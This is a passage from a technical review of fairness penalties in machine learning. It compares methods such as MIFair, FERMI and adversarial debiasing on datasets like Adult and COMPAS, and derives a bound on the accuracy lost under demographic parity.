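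There are two possible explanations. The optimiser may have failed to reduce the penalty at the higher weight, in which case a developer should change the training settings. Or the penalty may have fallen while the gap grew, in which case the penalty is a poor guide to the gap. Comparing the penalty's values at the two weights would help to tell which happened.

The choice of kernel also had a large effect. With the same penalty weight on the Adult dataset, a Laplacian kernel gave a parity gap of 0.033 and an accuracy of 83.5%, a Gaussian kernel 0.056 and 84.7%, and a polynomial kernel 0.065 and 85.1%. The gap and the accuracy rise together, so the kernels may simply have changed the penalty's effective strength.

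### Results that include the mutual information

Monnier and colleagues test most directly whether mutual information and the gaps between groups fall together, because they plot the mutual information next to the gap for every pair of groups. On the Adult dataset, with eight groups defined by race, sex and relationship status, most of the 28 gaps moved towards zero as the penalty weight rose and the mutual information fell. All the parity gaps were within 0.20 once the weight reached about 0.16. A limit of 0.20 is lenient, and the lender in the worked example would also meet it.

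For equal opportunity, the weight had to reach about 12.6, roughly 80 times as much, before all the gaps were within 0.20. Results were weakest for the non-white groups. Monnier and colleagues attribute this to scarce data, since the penalty uses only people with a positive label, who make up just a quarter of Adult. The bound on the equal opportunity gap is also weaker for small groups like these.

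In one experiment, training a model to equalise accuracy across groups shrank the accuracy gaps but barely improved the parity gaps and substantially widened the equal opportunity gaps. A falling penalty is therefore evidence only about the kind of gap it measures.

In an experiment on CelebA, a model predicted whether hair was blond, brown or black, with four groups defined by sex and by whether the person was labeled "chubby". The strongest penalty cut the mutual information by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%. Because the bound on the gap between groups is proportional to the square root of the mutual information, this cut lowers the bound by 80%.

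The next table compares MIFair with an earlier method by Cho and colleagues, which estimates score distributions with a kernel. The comparison uses a version of the Adult dataset with 20 groups. "Total distance" adds up how far each group's selection rate is from the overall rate. Penalty weights are shown as fractions of each method's own maximum.

| Weight | MIFair: accuracy | Total distance | Mutual information | Cho: accuracy | Total distance | Mutual information |
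|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 | 84.6% | 1.10 | 0.0283 |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 0.610 | 0.029 | 76.0% | 0.021 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% | 0.541 | 0.012 | 67.6% | 0.086 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 0.191 | 0.0045 | 60.2% | 0.081 | 0.0054 |

At a weight of 0.9, MIFair has the lower mutual information and the kernel method has the lower total distance. Monnier and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture bias differently. One difference is that mutual information weights groups by their share of the population, while the total distance counts all 20 groups equally. The total distance also gives a tighter bound on the largest gap here. No two groups can be further apart than the total, so MIFair's largest gap is at most 0.191. Its mutual information of 0.0045 nats allows a gap of 0.30 between two groups that each make up 5% of the population, and larger gaps between smaller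 groups.

But the table does not show that MIFair has the better trade-off. At the two highest weights, the kernel method is less accurate than answering "no" to everyone, so nobody would use it at those settings. A better comparison would measure accuracy at weights where both methods have the same gap.

One entry must also be wrong. If the total distance is 0.021, no gap exceeds 0.021, so the inequality I ≤ Δ · H(S) limits the mutual information between the decision and the 20 groups to 0.021 × ln 20, or 0.063 nats, but the printed value is 0.32.

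### Mutual information without the gap

Incremona and colleagues report the mutual information in the final decisions but no gap in selection rates, the reverse of what most researchers do. They tested their surrogate penalty on synthetic data and on the Dutch Census, where the protected attributes were sex and age in four bands. The table gives their results for the Dutch Census. Massaging changes some training labels, reweighting changes how much each record counts, and reject option classification changes uncertain decisions after training.

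| Method | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79.6% | 0.0126 |
| Surrogate penalty, weight 0.2 | 77.6% | 0.0097 |
| Surrogate penalty, weight 0.8 | 74.9% | 0.0080 |
| Adversarial debiasing, weight 0.6 | 77.1% | 0.0099 |
| Massaging | 76.3% | 0.0099 |
| Reweighting | 76.1% | 0.0097 |
| Reject option classification | 75.9% | 0.0096 |

At a weight of 0.2, the penalty reduced the mutual information by 23% and accuracy by two points, a slightly better trade-off than the other methods achieved. But that reduction lowers the bound on the gap by only 12%. If the logarithms are natural, the bound for two groups that each contain an eighth of the population falls from 0.32 to 0.28. The actual gaps may have shrunk by more or less than the bound did.

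The improvement on the synthetic data was larger. A weight of 0.7 cut the mutual information from 0.0229 to 0.0113 and accuracy from 79.2% to 78.7%. A transformer, a more elaborate network, reached almost the same mutual information, 0.0112, with an accuracy of 78.9%.

Because Incremona and colleagues generated this data, they could also change a person's protected attributes, redraw the features that depend on them and see whether the decision changed. Without a penalty, it changed in 51% of cases. At a penalty weight of 0.7, it still changed in 44% of cases for the simpler network and in 30% for the transformer, even though the two had almost the same mutual information. Some of these changes come from the random redrawing of features, which could alter a decision even if the protected attributes stayed the same. Still, mutual information compares group averages, so it can be low even when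 many individual decisions would change, because changes that help some members of a group and hurt others can cancel out.

### Does the choice of measure matter?

Rankings of penalties can reverse from one study to another. Laakom and colleagues also measured gaps between the sexes on COMPAS, using three of the penalties that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Penalty | Gap in Laakom and colleagues, 2,500 records | Gap in Liu and colleagues |
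|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| HSIC | 0.098 | 0.018 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.136 | 0.039 |

The penalty on average scores left the smallest gap in one study and the largest in the other. The studies used different training samples and penalty weights, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Results for adversarial training varied just as much. In tests by Incremona and colleagues, it did nearly as well as their own penalty. Liu and colleagues found that it barely changed the parity gap on the Adult dataset, leaving it at 0.163, and lowered accuracy by four points.

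Tuning probably caused some of these differences. Liu and colleagues list 15 candidate weights for their own penalty, from a millionth to 150, but only eight for the prejudice remover, from 0.05 to 1. A wider search gives a method more chances to do well. In each of these comparisons, the researchers who proposed one of the methods also tuned its competitors, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

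An earlier experiment more cleanly separates the effect of the measure from that of the algorithm. With a yes-or-no decision and two groups, chi-squared dependence is the square of maximal correlation. Lowy and colleagues point out that their method, FERMI, and two earlier ones, including that of Mary and colleagues, therefore had the same objective in their tests on Adult. FERMI still had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the others, even when every method used the full data at each step, so the difference must have come from how the methods estimated and minimised the penalty.

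The chi-squared identity suggests that this should be common. With two groups and a fixed overall selection rate, every penalty in f-FERM rises and falls with the gap, so switching divergences has much the same effect as changing λ. Baharlouei and colleagues found almost no difference between divergences with a single yes-or-no attribute, and no divergence that was best in every case. With more groups, the divergences can rank the same set of selection rates differently, so the choice of divergence could matter more.

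### Small batches and many groups

The methods differ most clearly when trained on small batches. Lowy and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Adult dataset with batches from 64 records down to one. With one record per batch, a plug-in penalty has no effect, and none of the methods compared with FERMI beat the crude baseline of randomly replacing predictions with the majority answer. FERMI, whose estimate is unbiased, did almost as well with batches of four as with the full data.

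FERMI also performed better than the other methods when group membership was mostly unknown. Lowy and colleagues hid the sex of 90% of the people in the Adult training data, which left about 3,000 records for the penalty. FERMI did only slightly worse than with complete data, while the other methods barely beat the crude baseline. However, Lowy and colleagues chose the hidden entries at random. If people from one group were less willing to state their sex, the remaining records could misrepresent the gap.

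One test used a neural network to detect toxic comments. Without a penalty, the network wrongly flagged more comments in the group for Muslims and Jews than in the group for Christians. FERMI and an MMD-based method called MinDiff performed about equally well with batches of 128, but FERMI was better with batches of 16.

To test FERMI with many protected attributes at once, Lowy and colleagues used Communities and Crime, a data set about US communities, and predicted whether crime was high, medium or low. They increased the number of yes-or-no attributes from one to 18, which gives 262,144 possible groups. At a fixed level of unfairness, FERMI had the lowest test error. Its lead grew as they added attributes and as they tightened the limit on unfairness, which they lowered to 0.02.

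The 0.02 limit has a different meaning here than it would for two large groups, because the data set has only about 2,000 communities. Nearly all the possible groups are empty, and many of the rest probably contain a single community. If the model makes definite predictions, a group of one has a rate of 0 or 1 for each outcome, so every group could be within 0.02 of the overall rates only if almost all communities received the same prediction. The reported violations must therefore either be calculated from predicted probabilities or leave out many of the groups.

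### Trade-off curves and guarantees

Most of the earlier studies plot accuracy against the gap between groups, with one point for each penalty weight. Gupta and colleagues summarised each curve as an area, with larger areas being better. On the Adult dataset, their method scored 0.307 and the next best scored 0.251.

A good curve shows that a method found useful models on the data tested, but it doesn't limit the gap of a model that nobody has measured. The method of Gupta and colleagues leads this comparison even though its default training objective gives no guarantee. An area also averages over gaps that may not interest the developer, so a method can score well by doing best at gaps around 0.10, which doesn't help a lender that needs a gap below 0.02.

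Lowy and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether FERMI does well because chi-squared dependence is an upper bound on other measures of unfairness, or because it is smooth and easy to compute. Their full-batch results on Adult count against the first explanation, at least for two groups, because methods with the same underlying objective did worse.

### The accuracy cost when base rates differ

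Some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable under demographic parity, whatever the penalty. Let b_s be the share of group s with a positive label, known as its *base rate*, and let e_s be the share of wrong decisions in the group. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if some decisions are wrong, so

|a_s − b_s| ≤ e_s

Getting from one group's base rate to the other's takes three steps: from b_A to a_A, from a_A to a_B, and from a_B to b_B. Their lengths are at most e_A, Δ and e_B. Therefore

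e_A + e_B ≥ |b_A − b_B| − Δ

In 2019, Zhao and Gordon proved the case with Δ = 0 in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The result holds for any classifier, including one that uses the protected attribute.

In the census records described at the start, about 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. With exact parity, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19%, so at least one is 9.5% or more. If a gap of 2 percentage points is allowed, the sum must be at least 17%.

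The inequality rules out perfect accuracy here, but it does not show that an imperfect model must lose accuracy. The unpenalised network that Liu and colleagues trained on Adult was wrong about 14.4% of people, and 68% of the people in the data are men. However those errors divide between the sexes, the two error rates add up to at least 0.21, which is already above the inequality's minimum of 0.19. The loss of two to four points in their experiments therefore does not follow from the inequality. It may come from the limits of what the features can predict or from imperfect training, and better methods could avoid the loss due to training.

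The bound also measures errors against the labels in the data, which may not be the right target. Lowy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits whose colour almost determined the label, then tested it on black-and-white digits. Treating colour as the protected attribute raised the error on the training data but cut the error on the test data from about 80% to about 30%, because the penalty stopped the model from relying on colour, which helped only in training. If a lender's past records are similarly misleading about one group, some of the accuracy that a penalty appears to lose may be accuracy at reproducing old mistakes.
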